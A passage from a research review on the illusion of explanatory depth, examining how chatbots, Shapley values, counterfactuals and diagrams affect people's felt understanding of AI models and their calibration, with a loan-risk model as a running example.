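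This is surprising because Meyers and colleagues found that trying to explain one thing lowers people's confidence about others, which would suggest that the people without help should have been less confident. Perhaps considering an answer silently is too easy to reveal gaps in understanding. Or perhaps ChatGPT's detailed answers showed people how much a good explanation contains, much as an expert's account did in the 2002 experiments.

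The two experiments can't show whether asking ChatGPT lowered confidence or whether reading any good answer would have, because no group read the same answers without asking. Their results don't contradict Aslanov and Felmer, because someone who has just read ChatGPT's account of zippers may overestimate how well she could repeat it and still doubt that she could explain cloudy nights.

### Estimating one's own score

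People also use chatbots to solve problems. In a 2024 experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people who answered 20 logic questions with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by about 3.5 points. In a press report on the work, *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, Dolan (2025) describes this as AI distorting people's ability to judge their own performance. Showing that requires a comparison with people who work alone, which Fernandes and colleagues made in a second experiment, where they also promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

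| | With ChatGPT | Without ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| People | 245 | 207 |
| Questions solved, out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Questions people thought they had solved | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Average overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Confidence when right (0–100) | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence when wrong (0–100) | 83 | 73 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 questions and their estimates of those scores by 3.5, so it did not make them overestimate themselves more. Dolan mentions the group without ChatGPT but not how much it overestimated, which is the figure a reader most needs. In the first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues compared their participants with 3,543 people from an earlier study who worked without AI, and the AI users seemed more biased. The comparison in the second experiment is more reliable because the researchers recruited both groups for that experiment and offered them the same bonus.

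Dolan also writes that high and low performers who used ChatGPT overestimated their scores by similar amounts. In the first experiment, however, the 110 lowest scorers overestimated by 4.5 questions and the 22 highest by 1.7. Fernandes and colleagues make a narrower claim based on a statistical model. In that model, less skilled people judged their own performance less accurately than a bias shared by everyone would explain, but only when they worked without AI. This may be because ChatGPT helped everyone with the same questions, which made their scores more similar.

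People who use AI don't always overestimate themselves. In an experiment reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test of six questions, and all five groups predicted too low. People in the group without AI scored 0.93 points more than they had predicted, and people who had only an AI assistant scored 0.53 more. The differences among the five groups were not significant (*p* = 0.22).

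### Understanding ChatGPT itself

A person can learn how a zipper works from ChatGPT without learning how ChatGPT works or what it will answer next. Participants in these experiments didn't have to predict the chatbot's answers, so the results can't show that people overestimate their understanding of an AI model. They do suggest an experiment in which some lenders see the Shapley values for a loan decision in a table and others get the same values by asking a chatbot. If asking makes people overestimate what they have learned, the lenders who asked should do worse than they expect at predicting the model's decision on the next applicant.

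Elsayed and Verheyen (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, asked 170 people to rate their understanding of how ChatGPT works. Most were university students, and none studied computer science. After practising with the 2002 rating scale, they gave an average rating of 4.17 out of 7. Eighty then explained step by step how ChatGPT produces its answers, including how it selects and verifies information. The other 90 read a university's warning against submitting AI-written text.

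Ratings of understanding fell among students who explained how ChatGPT works (*p* < 0.001), as they had for zippers and locks. Ratings rose among those who read the warning (*p* = 0.01), although it did not explain how ChatGPT works. Elsayed and Verheyen suggest that these students may have felt they were supposed to understand more after reading about ChatGPT, or may have judged their understanding by whether they knew what ChatGPT is for. About 36% of the written explanations described using ChatGPT rather than how it works, as in one student's answer, "I ask it questions and it answers me."

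The rise in the comparison group's ratings makes the fall in the explaining group's ratings more convincing, because people usually give lower ratings the second time they rate something. But it also means that comparing the two groups exaggerates the effect of explaining, since part of the difference comes from the warning. Elsayed and Verheyen also didn't test whether the students could predict what ChatGPT would do.

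Fernandes and colleagues came closer to such a test. After their first experiment, people guessed on average that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the 20 questions, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. A few guesses above 20 inflated the average, but even the best scorers guessed 18. People had just watched ChatGPT answer these questions, though nobody had told them which answers were right. About 59% of them relied on it heavily, often pasting in the question and accepting the answer, so when they estimated their own score they were largely estimating ChatGPT's. People with ChatGPT may therefore have overestimated their scores because they overrated ChatGPT, while people without it may have overestimated theirs by the same amount because they overrated themselves.

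In both experiments, people who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20. Fernandes and colleagues measured this understanding with a questionnaire, not a test, so the correlations don't establish that knowing about AI makes people overconfident. People who rate themselves highly on everything would report both a good understanding of AI and a high score on the logic questions, regardless of how much they knew about either.

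## What causes the illusion, and which causes AI explanations set off

People can rate their understanding of a device lower when they see its parts than when they see it whole. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, asked 329 students how well they understood how 41 devices work, such as cars, staplers and air fryers. Half of the students saw a picture of each device as it normally looks. The other half saw its parts, such as a stapler in six pieces or a car with its bonnet open. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for whole devices and 4.22 for those with their parts showing. Only the spray bottle got about the same rating either way.

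That difference of 1.15 points is larger than any drop that Körner and colleagues or Meyers and colleagues found after people wrote explanations. Zemla and Corral think it arises because people confuse knowing how to use an object with knowing how it works. In ordinary English, someone who staples papers every day can be said to know how a stapler works, and a person who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to connect her phone, not to learn about radio waves. On this account, people can rate how well they can use the stapler when they see a picture of it whole, but a picture of the pieces makes them think about the mechanism.

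But the pieces may have shown students that they didn't recognise what was inside, which is a sensible reason to give a lower rating. Zemla and Corral therefore ran a second experiment, with 381 students and no pictures. Alongside each device, one group answered a true-or-false question about a mechanism, such as whether scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. Another group answered questions about use, such as whether people use alarm clocks to wake up on time. None of the questions were about the devices being rated, and nobody learned whether their answers were right. Ratings averaged 4.84 with the questions about mechanisms, 5.10 with those about use and 5.11 in a third group without questions. People may therefore think about use unless something prompts them to think about mechanisms.

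The effect was less than a quarter as large as in the first experiment, so most of the pictures' effect may have had another cause. The questions about mechanisms were also harder, and may have lowered students' confidence in general, much as trying to explain a zipper made people doubt their understanding of snow. A general loss of confidence should lower the ratings for all devices about equally, but the devices whose ratings fell most in one experiment tended to be those whose ratings fell most in the other, though the correlation was weak (*r* = 0.32). Zemla and Corral suggest giving people hard maths problems instead, to see whether ratings fall as much. They didn't test what students knew, so the lower ratings may not have been more accurate.

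### Knowing how to use a device

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had tested the same confusion in an experiment where people did have to explain. They asked some of their 83 students to rate their general understanding of devices, as in the 2002 study, and others to rate how deeply they understood the "physical-mechanical workings". Everyone then explained a zipper and a manual air pump. Ratings fell less after the more specific instruction (*d* = 0.60), and the drop disappeared for the air pump. The combined analysis overstates the certainty of this result because it treats each student's ratings of the two devices as if they came from different people, but the effect was also significant for each device separately.

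However, a similar instruction from Meyers and colleagues hardly changed the drop. Natural phenomena give a better idea of how much confusing use with mechanism can explain, because people don't use things like earthquakes. Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion for earthquakes and tides too, and concluded that this confusion was a small factor. According to Zemla and Corral, the illusion was somewhat smaller for natural phenomena than for devices, though the difference was only borderline significant.

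### Parts in plain sight

Rozenblit and Keil gave more weight to a cause that seems to predict the opposite of the result with the exposed staplers. People can often work out how a can opener works by looking at it, and may then mistake what they can see for what they already know. They should therefore overrate their understanding most when a device's parts are visible. In the 2002 studies, people did give higher first ratings to devices with a higher ratio of visible to hidden parts, and the correlation was strong. The bicycle drawings also fit this explanation. Far fewer people made errors when they had a real bicycle in front of them, so much of what they seemed to know about bicycles came from looking at one.

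Zemla and Corral object that devices with mostly visible parts also tend to have fewer parts. A can opener is easier to understand than a television, so people may be right to rate their understanding of it higher. Their own experiment avoids this problem by comparing ratings of the same devices.

Both findings could still be right, because a bicycle chain is a familiar sight and the inside of a stapler isn't. Familiar parts may make people feel that they understand a device, while unfamiliar parts remind them that they don't. The way a picture presents the parts may matter too. The American Marketing Association's *What Do IKEA, LEGO, and Apple Have in Common* (2024) describes research finding that advertisements and manuals that show a product's insides help customers understand how it works and increase what they will pay for it. Companies have good reason to choose clear pictures, whereas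 Zemla and Corral took theirs from internet searches, and some showed parts scattered haphazardly.

### Names, endings and practice

A person who can name the pins and springs in a lock may mistake this for knowing what the parts do. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes a broader version of this mistake, in which people assume that because they understand what they can observe of something, they also understand its underlying mechanism. In the bicycle experiments, many people got the chain wrong even though the answer sheet supplied the words "frame", "pedals" and "chain". But everyone had the names, so we can't tell whether the names raised anyone's rating. An experimenter could test this by teaching one group only the names of a lock's parts and comparing its ratings with those of an untaught group.

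Another proposed cause is that an explanation of a device has no obvious end. *Illusion of Explanatory Depth* (2006), a blog post on the research, suggests that this makes it hard for people to know when they know enough, and that stories are easier to judge because they have a beginning and an end. The small drop in ratings for film plots in 2002 supports this, but Meyers later found that ratings for film plots fell as well. An experiment on internet search provides better support: people judged their explanations more accurately after the experimenters had aligned their standards for a good answer. But a missing standard can't be the whole cause, because Rozenblit and Keil's participants had the illusion even after learning what ratings of 1, 4 and 7 would require.

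People also rarely have to explain how a zipper works, so they rarely find out that they can't. They get far more practice at cooking pasta, and they judge their knowledge of it well. That comparison alone is weak evidence, because the two tasks differ in other ways. Wilson's students provide more direct evidence, since their ratings of devices they had explained were still low a week later. If one attempt lowered their ratings for that long, most of them had probably made few attempts before.

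### Abstract thinking and ease

Someone who thinks of a zipper as something that closes a jacket will notice fewer gaps in her knowledge than someone who thinks about the teeth and the slider. Zemla and Corral describe experiments from 2010 in which Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla tested this idea. In one, people rated how well they understood either how a ballpoint pen works or how its parts enable it to work. Mentioning the parts lowered people's first ratings and reduced the illusion. However, it also made clear that the question was about the mechanism, so the result equally supports the explanation that people confuse knowing how to use an object with knowing how it works.

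In another experiment, people first explained either why or how they do things such as getting dressed or backing up a computer. The "why" question was meant to make them think abstractly and the "how" question concretely. The questions changed the size of the illusion but not people's first ratings. This fits the theory poorly, because abstract thinking should hide gaps in understanding when people first rate themselves. Zemla and Corral offer two possible reasons: describing how to get dressed gives a procedure rather than a mechanism, and everyone had already read an example showing what kind of understanding to rate.

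After the first rating, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had some students list things that resembled the device and compare them with it. This should have helped the students write deeper explanations, but it made their ratings drop more (*d* = 0.45). The comparison came too late to have inflated the first rating, so an experiment can make the drop larger without making anyone more overconfident at the start. This is one more reason not to treat the drop as a direct measure of the illusion.

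A simpler explanation for the illusion is ease of processing. People judge their understanding within seconds, partly by how familiar something is and how easily they can take it in, and neither is a good guide. Zemla and Corral cite a study in which fewer than half of the participants could pick the real US penny out of fifteen drawings. In another, people who had watched a video of a pilot landing a plane felt more confident that they could land one safely, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". People also said they understood findings about the brain better when they saw images of brain activity than a bar chart of the same information.

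If quick impressions cause the illusion, people who think more carefully should have less of it. In the experiment with exposed parts, students gave lower ratings if they did well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer or had better working memory. Neither pattern appeared in the second experiment. But Gaviria and Corredor found that differences in memory performance associated with cognitive load predicted the illusion, so memory may play some part.

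### Counting experts' knowledge as one's own

People may also feel that they understand something because somebody else does. Sloman and Rabb (2016), in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, had people read short news reports that described invented discoveries, such as glowing rocks, without explaining them. Across four experiments, people rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists understood the phenomenon. The effect disappeared when the scientists were keeping their explanation secret, so it seems to depend on people thinking they could access the knowledge. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, found the effect in China as well.

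*You Understand, So I Understand* (Jones and Haga, 2025) repeated the experiment with 291 Americans, who read about humming stalactites and rocks that melt in water. Scores for understanding were 3.11 when scientists understood the phenomenon and 2.70 when they didn't. Jones and Haga reversed the answers about the second report each person read, so these scores are not ordinary ratings from 1 to 5.

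The difference was larger when people were asked whether they had received an explanation, with scores of 3.21 and 2.54. Jones and Haga argue that people can't have mistaken the report for an explanation, because they would have done so in both conditions. But only one version said that scientists had "thoroughly explained" the stalactites. A hurried reader could have taken that to mean the report contained the explanation, which would produce the difference in scores.

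Their second study is easier to interpret because each of its 396 participants read only one text. It described a court hearing in which an expert used an invented technique called Cognitive Intent Imaging. People rated their own understanding of the technique at 2.07 out of 5 when the expert understood it, and 1.52 when the expert didn't. Both ratings are low, so people didn't think they understood it well. When the expert understood the technique, people's belief that it was real was also 0.36 points higher and their trust in it 0.50 points higher, which is about as large as the difference in their own understanding. They may have formed a better opinion of the technique as a whole, which would have raised all three ratings.

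Jones and Haga propose that people borrow understanding from those who seem similar to them. People did feel that an expert who understood the technique thought more like them. But this similarity accounts for only about a sixth of the effect on felt understanding, which was 0.55 points in total and 0.46 points after allowing for similarity.

### The same causes in AI displays

In the table, "tested" means an experimenter varied this part of an AI display and measured felt understanding or predictability. "Indirectly supported" means related results fit, and "conjectured" means the match is only plausible.

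| Part of the display | Cause it may set off | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named features with scores | Taking names for a mechanism; no clear standard for a complete explanation | A Shapley chart made people feel better able to predict loan decisions, but nobody varied the names or the total | Conjectured |
| Colour | Ease of processing | A classifier felt more predictable with heatmaps than with bar charts of the same scores | Tested, though nobody measured ease |
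| Fluent prose | Ease of processing | People more often said that a one-sided argument helped them understand a model than that its full reasoning trace did | Indirectly supported |
| An explanation at hand | Counting others' knowledge as one's own | Ratings rise when scientists have an accessible explanation, and after internet searches | Indirectly supported |
| Agreement with the user's own judgement | Answering an easier question | People didn't notice that a noisier sentiment classifier had become less predictable | Indirectly supported |

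The loan-risk model shows how names and scores might mislead. It consists of 100 decision trees, and a lender who saw them would probably react like the students who saw a stapler in pieces. The shaded table instead shows the lender familiar features, credit history and dependants, so it is more like a bicycle than an open stapler. The scores may also make the explanation look complete because they add up exactly to the prediction, even when they hide an interaction between features.

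Colour has the closest parallel outside AI. People gave higher ratings when shown the brain images or the heatmaps than when shown bar charts of the same information, but heatmaps differ from bar charts in more than colour.

When a model's output agrees with what a lender already thinks, she may judge whether the answer makes sense to her instead of whether she understands the model, much as people seem to answer an easier question when asked how well they understand staplers. With language models, this is a very poor test of understanding, because a plausible explanation may be no guide to the model's other answers, as Chen and colleagues found. Chatbots may also lead people into the original confusion between knowing how to use something and knowing how it works, since many of the students who tried to explain how ChatGPT works described using it instead.

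The effect of having an explanation at hand is harder to predict. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that illusions of understanding will grow as search engines and AI make answers easier to get, especially if people overestimate what the source knows. But in the two experiments with unrelated questions, using ChatGPT made people less confident that they could explain things. Sloman and Rabb's result about secrecy suggests a more specific test. If lenders count the developers' knowledge as their own, they should feel they understand a model better when its developers publish an explanation that the lenders never open, but not when the developers keep the explanation a trade secret.

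Showing people the real mechanism doesn't always lower their sense of understanding. John-Mathews's table of points, which was the whole loan model, raised both how well people felt they understood the model and how well they did when tested on it. Seeing a model's parts may reduce confidence mainly when there are too many to follow.

At the 2026 Americas Conference on Information Systems (AMCIS), researchers presented a plan to compare two kinds of AI explanation: counterfactuals and feature-importance scores such as Shapley values. They predict that counterfactuals will cause a larger illusion of explanatory depth, because counterfactuals are simpler and more intuitive and may not reflect the model's underlying logic. They will randomly give each participant one kind of explanation, compare how well participants think they understand with how well they do on a test, and measure the quality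 of their decisions. They had no results when they presented the plan.

John-Mathews's results give the prediction some support. People with counterfactuals felt about as able to predict the next loan decision as people with a Shapley chart, but got fewer predictions right. However, they agreed less strongly than the Shapley group that they understood the algorithm, so the answer may depend on how the researchers word the question. Counterfactuals also improved people's predictions in the drink-driving experiment, which counts against the prediction. The plan doesn't mention a group without explanations, so the experiment could show which kind of explanation causes the larger illusion, but not whether either kind makes it worse than having no explanation.

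The researchers also expect experts to be less susceptible, because experts already know which facts matter. An experienced lender would notice if a model gave great weight to something irrelevant. But she also has firmer opinions about who will default, which she could mistake for knowledge of the model.

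## Asking users to put a model's reasoning into their own words

If people overrate their understanding of something until they try to explain it, an AI interface could require articulation, which means explaining the model's reasoning in their own words. A lender, for example, would have to state how the loan model works before relying on it. In the loan study, writing such an explanation lowered ratings of understanding among participants on a video call but hardly changed them among participants working alone online.

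Putting the model's reasoning into her own words could reduce the lender's unfounded confidence or improve her understanding of the model, and it may do one without the other. Suppose she expects to predict 16 of the next 20 outputs correctly but would actually get 11. If writing an explanation makes her expect 12, she is much better calibrated and may check more cases, but she will still get 11. To get 15, she has to learn something about the model, and her own explanation contains only what she already believes.

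### Lower confidence, same knowledge

Imagining an explanation can also lower people's ratings of their own understanding. Johnson, Murphy and Messer (2016), in *Reflecting on explanatory ability*, report nine experiments in which people briefly thought about how well they could explain something before rating their understanding of it. According to Jarrett (2016), in *Most of us are overconfident about how much we understand things*, the instructions told them to imagine explaining an object such as a treadmill to an expert "in a step-by-step, causally-connected manner, with no gaps". For complicated objects, this lowered ratings nearly as much as writing a full explanation and took a twentieth of the time. Telling people just to reflect carefully on their understanding lowered ratings much less.

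Johnson and colleagues think the instruction makes people notice how complicated an object is, which would explain why it worked less well for simple objects. Twenty seconds of reflection had no more effect than five, so people probably weren't composing explanations in their heads. A model with 100 decision trees is surely complicated enough for the method to work. But people don't learn how something works by thinking about it for five seconds, so the method can only correct their confidence.

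When Wilson's students returned a week after explaining household devices, only 22 of the 133 said they had looked up any devices from the first session, so lower confidence may not lead many people to learn more. Some of those 22 might have looked devices up anyway, since every student had explained something and there was no comparison group.

Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, measured both confidence and knowledge. German students training to be primary school teachers watched a seven-and-a-half-minute video about energy. Some then spent up to 30 minutes applying its four principles to new cases, such as a car driving uphill. In a second study, another group restated the principles using the video's examples. All the students took the same kind of multiple-choice test about a month before the video and again at the end of the session.

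| Group | Felt understanding after video (1–5) | Felt understanding after task | Test score before | Test score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, new cases | 3.60 | 3.30 | 39% | 49% |
| Study 1, video only | 3.59 | No task | 39% | 50% |
| Study 2, new cases | 3.57 | 3.21 | 41% | 57% |
| Study 2, restating | 3.70 | 3.53 | 44% | 60% |
| Study 2, video only | 3.57 | No task | 29% | 49% |

In Study 1, working on new cases lowered felt understanding (*d* = 0.69) but left test scores at the level reached with the video alone. In Study 2, the groups given tasks had higher final scores, but they had also started with higher scores, and the group that only watched the video improved the most.

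Students' sense of understanding may have dropped partly because they rated it twice. The questionnaire also changed, because some statements about the video no longer applied after the task. Comparing the two kinds of task avoids most of this problem. Ratings fell by 0.36 points among students who worked on new cases and by 0.17 among those who restated the video, and the difference was just significant (*p* = 0.04). Students who repeat an explanation in their own words can stay close to it, but those who try to apply it to a new case may find that they can't.

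Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer also argue that the task made students better judges of their own knowledge. In Study 1, felt understanding correlated with test scores at 0.36 among students who did the task, compared with 0.21 among those who only watched. With about 90 students in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

### Trying a stated rule on new applicants

An interface could ask the lender to state the rule she thinks the model follows, predict its output for a new applicant, and then revise her rule after seeing the actual output. For example, the invented loan model from earlier predicts a 62% risk for applicants with both a missed payment and a temporary job, and 22% for everyone else. The lender has seen one applicant with both, and the explanation of that prediction attributed 15 percentage points to each fact.

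| Rule she states | New applicant | Her prediction | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact adds 15 points | Missed payment only | 47% | 22% |
| Only the temporary job matters | Temporary job only | 62% | 22% |
| Only the combination matters | Neither | 22% | 22% |

Her first rule is a fair summary of the display, so the first output exposes the mistake where writing the rule out more carefully would not have. Her second rule fits both applicants she has seen, but it is also wrong. It fails only for people who have a temporary job and no missed payment, a quarter of all applicants. If the interface chose applicants at random, there would be a 32% chance that the next four all fit her rule (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). If she has entered her rule, the software can look for an applicant for whom the rule and the model give different results, which is a good reason to ask for the rule as well as the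 predictions.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on this whole procedure with an AI model. Röber and colleagues had people predict house prices and then showed them the AI's answers, but did not ask them to state a rule. Feedback of any kind is fairly unusual in this field. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) counted ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance in the main task.

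*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) compares people's descriptions of an algorithm's rule with their predictions of its behaviour. People whose description fully matched the rule made correct predictions 97.5% of the time, and those with a close match did so 90% of the time. In all but one condition, most people's descriptions matched neither fully nor closely, so finding the rule was harder than applying it. However, 8% of participants got at least 80% of their predictions right while describing a rule that had little or nothing to do with the real one.

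Users of chatbots could make predictions too. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show various traits. They overestimated desirable traits and underestimated undesirable ones, compared with measurements of the model's internal activity. Someone about to give such a chatbot to other people would want to discover these errors first.

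### Asking questions about an explanation

*Explanation Navigator*, published in September 2026, tested a chatbot that corrects people who read too much into an explanation. Its 316 online participants looked at explanations of how a model scored two applicants for a higher credit card limit. Those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each applicant, but no participant had to state a rule.

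Some participants saw Shapley values, and others saw curves showing how an applicant's score would change if one fact changed and the rest stayed the same. If someone looking at Shapley values asked whether a higher income would raise the score, the chatbot would say that these values don't show that, explain why, and display a curve that does. A second group had a simpler chatbot that only pointed out the limit, and a third group had no chatbot.

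Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | Shapley values, all ten | Shapley values, the six | Curves, all ten | Curves, the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49.3% | 28.7% | 40.1% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 61.5% | 49.7% | 49.2% | 34.3% |
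| Full chatbot | 76.0% | 65.7% | 72.0% | 60.6% |

These gains are among the largest in the literature on AI explanations, although the published percentages for Shapley values are slightly inconsistent. Averaging the scores on the two kinds of question gives 44% without a chatbot and 72% with the full chatbot, but the gain is still about 27 points.

The full chatbot also raised accuracy by about 13 points on the questions that the explanation could answer. So the gain can't have come only from people learning to answer "cannot tell" after the chatbot had told them so often what an explanation couldn't show. Extra time may account for some of it. People with the full chatbot took 16 minutes over the study, compared with 10 for people without a chatbot, and the study had no group that spent the extra time with only the explanations.

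The test measured whether people could read an explanation properly, not whether they could predict the model. Still, if a lender knows that the 15 points attributed to a missed payment don't show what the model would predict without the missed payment, she will not confidently answer 47%. Ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand did not change significantly, so ratings alone would not have shown the improvement.

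### Explaining back to a chatbot

In other recent experiments, people explained things back to a chatbot, but they were learning a subject rather than studying a model. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students, to one of four chatbots. One answered questions normally. Another asked people to explain its answer in their own words, then commented on their explanation. The other two offered counterarguments or hints.

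People who learned an academic concept from a chatbot and explained the concept back scored 2.36 out of 3 on a written question, compared with 1.90 for those who used the ordinary chatbot. They also rated their understanding lower, at 4.32 out of 5 compared with 4.65. A designer would want both results, but each group had only about 21 people and the difference in scores was not significant (*p* = 0.07). The ordinary chatbot also gave longer answers and had no buttons for quizzes or summaries, so explaining back was not the only difference between the groups. On a puzzle about weighing coins, only people whose chatbot gave hints did significantly better than those with the ordinary one (*p* = 0.002), so working through a problem may teach people more than restating the answer.

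Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Less, Explain More*, gave 92 people an hour of calculus practice. After solving each problem, one group wrote down the reasoning and a language model marked it. This group averaged 17 problems, compared with 59 in a group that wrote nothing, but the two groups' final test scores were almost identical, at 85.2% and 84.6%.

The final test also included problems that didn't give enough information for an answer. The writers explained these problems better, by 12 percentage points (*p* = 0.03), but were not significantly more likely to choose "not enough information" (*p* = 0.18). A lender gains little from explaining a model better if she still makes the same predictions.

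### Effort and reluctance

A lender with 50 applications to read will not write an essay about each, but a designer could ask her to state the model's rule in her own words when she starts using it and again when its developers change it. More frequent repetition may add little, because when Wilson's students explained the same devices a second time, their ratings fell by only 0.2 points. Johnson and colleagues' instruction takes a few seconds and could serve as a quick reminder.

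People who don't want to think about the model are harder to help. Buçinca and Malaya (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making 199 people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions than with ordinary explanations, but those who enjoy thinking benefited more. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such methods failed to reduce the AI's influence on psychiatric judgements about who might become violent, particularly among people who enjoy thinking less.

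Showing people the answers doesn't guarantee that they will revise their views either. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) classed 115 of its 240 participants as not updating their belief about an AI in at least one task, despite feedback. Experimental results also come mostly from patient people. In the calculus experiment, 104 of the 196 people who passed the screening dropped out. The rates were similar in every group, so the writing probably wasn't the cause. A lender has her own money at stake, which may make her more willing to make the effort than an online volunteer, but nobody has tested that.

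### Wrong accounts

Writing down a wrong account could also make someone more attached to it. Psychologists have repeatedly found that after people explain why an event might happen, they think it more likely, even when they know the event is hypothetical. The nine people interviewed for *Explanation Navigator* had to say how they reached each answer. One reasoned that three facts had counted against an applicant, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". Saying this aloud did not help the person notice the mistake, and seeing more explanations sometimes made people more confident in a wrong interpretation.

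Reflection may also work less well on the kind of text that AI systems produce. *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes three studies in which explaining their reasons made people less impressed by vague, profound-sounding statements but did not change how they judged nonsense that sounded scientific.

Comparing the lender's prediction with the model's output on a well-chosen new case is a better check, because a prediction of 62% is clearly wrong when the model's output is 22%. She can still explain the error away, as some participants in the loan study did when they called the AI illogical. The interface would therefore have to ask her for a new rule and test that too.

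### Confidence that people should keep

Some people understand a model well, and putting its reasoning into words could make them doubt their understanding. Meyers and colleagues found that explaining one thing also lowers people's confidence about others. People who can explain the model well may have some protection, since Wilson's students lowered their ratings less when they thought their explanation was more complete. But losing confidence can also do harm. According to the title of *The Paradox of Explaining*, feeling unknowledgeable can keep learners from using effective strategies.

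Asking users to predict the model's decisions has an advantage because it can also raise their confidence. If a lender states the right rule and then correctly predicts the model's decisions on ten varied applicants, she has good reason to feel surer than before. Reflecting on how hard the model would be to explain doesn't give her that evidence.

### Letting a chatbot write the account

A user who is asked to describe a model in her own words can now have a chatbot do it. Reading a fluent account instead of struggling to produce one could undo the benefit of the exercise. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, text written by a language model raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on the study's rating scale, but the study did not test whether people had learned more.

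A tutor designed to help users can end up doing the work for them. In the calculus experiment, the language model supplied a reference explanation after two failed attempts. In the paper's illustration of the interface, the user's first attempt is "Because it is what it is". After a second attempt and a reference answer, the user's final entry repeats that answer almost word for word. An interface for lenders could accept whatever text they submit but test their understanding through predictions they make with the chatbot closed.

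## From felt understanding to trust and adoption

Many people would rather have a doctor than an algorithm check their skin for cancer, although algorithms often do such tasks better. One reason may be that people feel they know what a doctor does. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) tested whether that feeling is justified and whether explaining the algorithm makes people more willing to use it. They ran five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people and then bought advertisements for a real skin cancer app.

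### A dermatologist and an algorithm

In the first experiment, people read that either a doctor or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin. They rated their understanding of the process from 1 to 7, explained the process in writing, and then rated their understanding again.

| | Before explaining | After explaining | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 5.08 | 4.52 | 0.56 |
| Algorithm | 3.99 | 3.83 | 0.16 |

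Boston University's research summary *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) reports that only the drop for doctors was significant. So people seem to have overrated their understanding of doctors more than their understanding of algorithms. But explaining narrowed the gap by only about a third, from 1.09 points to 0.69. The remaining gap could reflect real knowledge, since someone who has visited a dermatologist has seen one examine a mole but has probably never seen an algorithm do anything. It could also reflect overconfidence that remained after one attempt at explaining.

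Two later experiments tested a remedy by showing some participants a single diagram of how a doctor or an algorithm diagnoses skin cancer. One diagram used four features that doctors look for in a mole: asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. Another showed the algorithm comparing a photograph of the mole with libraries of harmless and cancerous moles. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to use a service that relied on the doctor or the algorithm.

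| Rating from 1 to 7 | Doctor, no diagram | Doctor, diagram | Algorithm, no diagram | Algorithm, diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding, one experiment | 5.31 | 5.79 | 4.20 | 5.71 |
| Willingness to use, same experiment | 5.18 | 5.32 | 4.61 | 5.31 |
| Felt understanding, other experiment | 5.20 | 6.15 | 4.50 | 5.92 |
| Willingness to use, same experiment | 5.73 | 6.07 | 4.66 | 5.49 |

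The diagram removed people's preference for the doctor in one experiment and roughly halved it in the other. People who saw a diagram rated their understanding twice, and some may have raised their second rating because they assumed the diagram was supposed to help. Everyone rated their willingness only once, so that comparison is less open to this bias.

The diagrams also raised people's felt understanding of doctors. After one diagram, people rated their understanding of the algorithm at 5.71 or 5.92. People in the first experiment had rated their understanding of doctors lower, at 5.08, and still reduced that rating after trying to explain what a doctor does. Nobody had to explain the algorithm after seeing the diagram, so some of the increase may be the same illusion. Someone who knows that an app compares her mole with a library still can't say what it will conclude about a mole that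 looks a little like both kinds.

For the field test, Cadario and colleagues ran two Google search advertisements for SkinVision, a skin cancer app, over five days. One said that the app's algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other added a few words of explanation, saying that the algorithm checks how similar moles are to cancerous ones in shape, size and colour. The advertisements appeared 14,013 times. People clicked on the one with the explanation 6.36% of the time and on the other 3.29% of the time.

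However, people who clicked didn't necessarily download the app, and nobody asked them how well they felt they understood it. The total of 698 clicks and the two click rates imply that the advertisement with the explanation appeared about 7,700 times and the other about 6,300. Google evidently didn't split viewers evenly, and different kinds of people may have seen each advertisement.

### Why a judge seems easier to understand

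Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, propose that people imagine how they would make a decision and assume that a human expert does much the same, but are less ready to assume this of an algorithm. The first experiments compared a judge, a radiologist and a recruiter with algorithms doing the same jobs (Young, 2022, *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*). People felt they understood the human experts better, and trying to explain the process lowered their ratings of their own understanding more for the humans than for the algorithms.

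In a test of the proposal, 400 people read about assessing whether a prisoner would reoffend after early release. Half read that ordinary people are pretty good at this, and half that they are very bad at it. Participants then rated their understanding of how either a judge or an algorithm makes this assessment, before and after explaining it.

| What people read about the task | Judge, before | Judge, after | Algorithm, before | Algorithm, after |
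|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4.64 | 3.26 | 3.96 | 3.23 |
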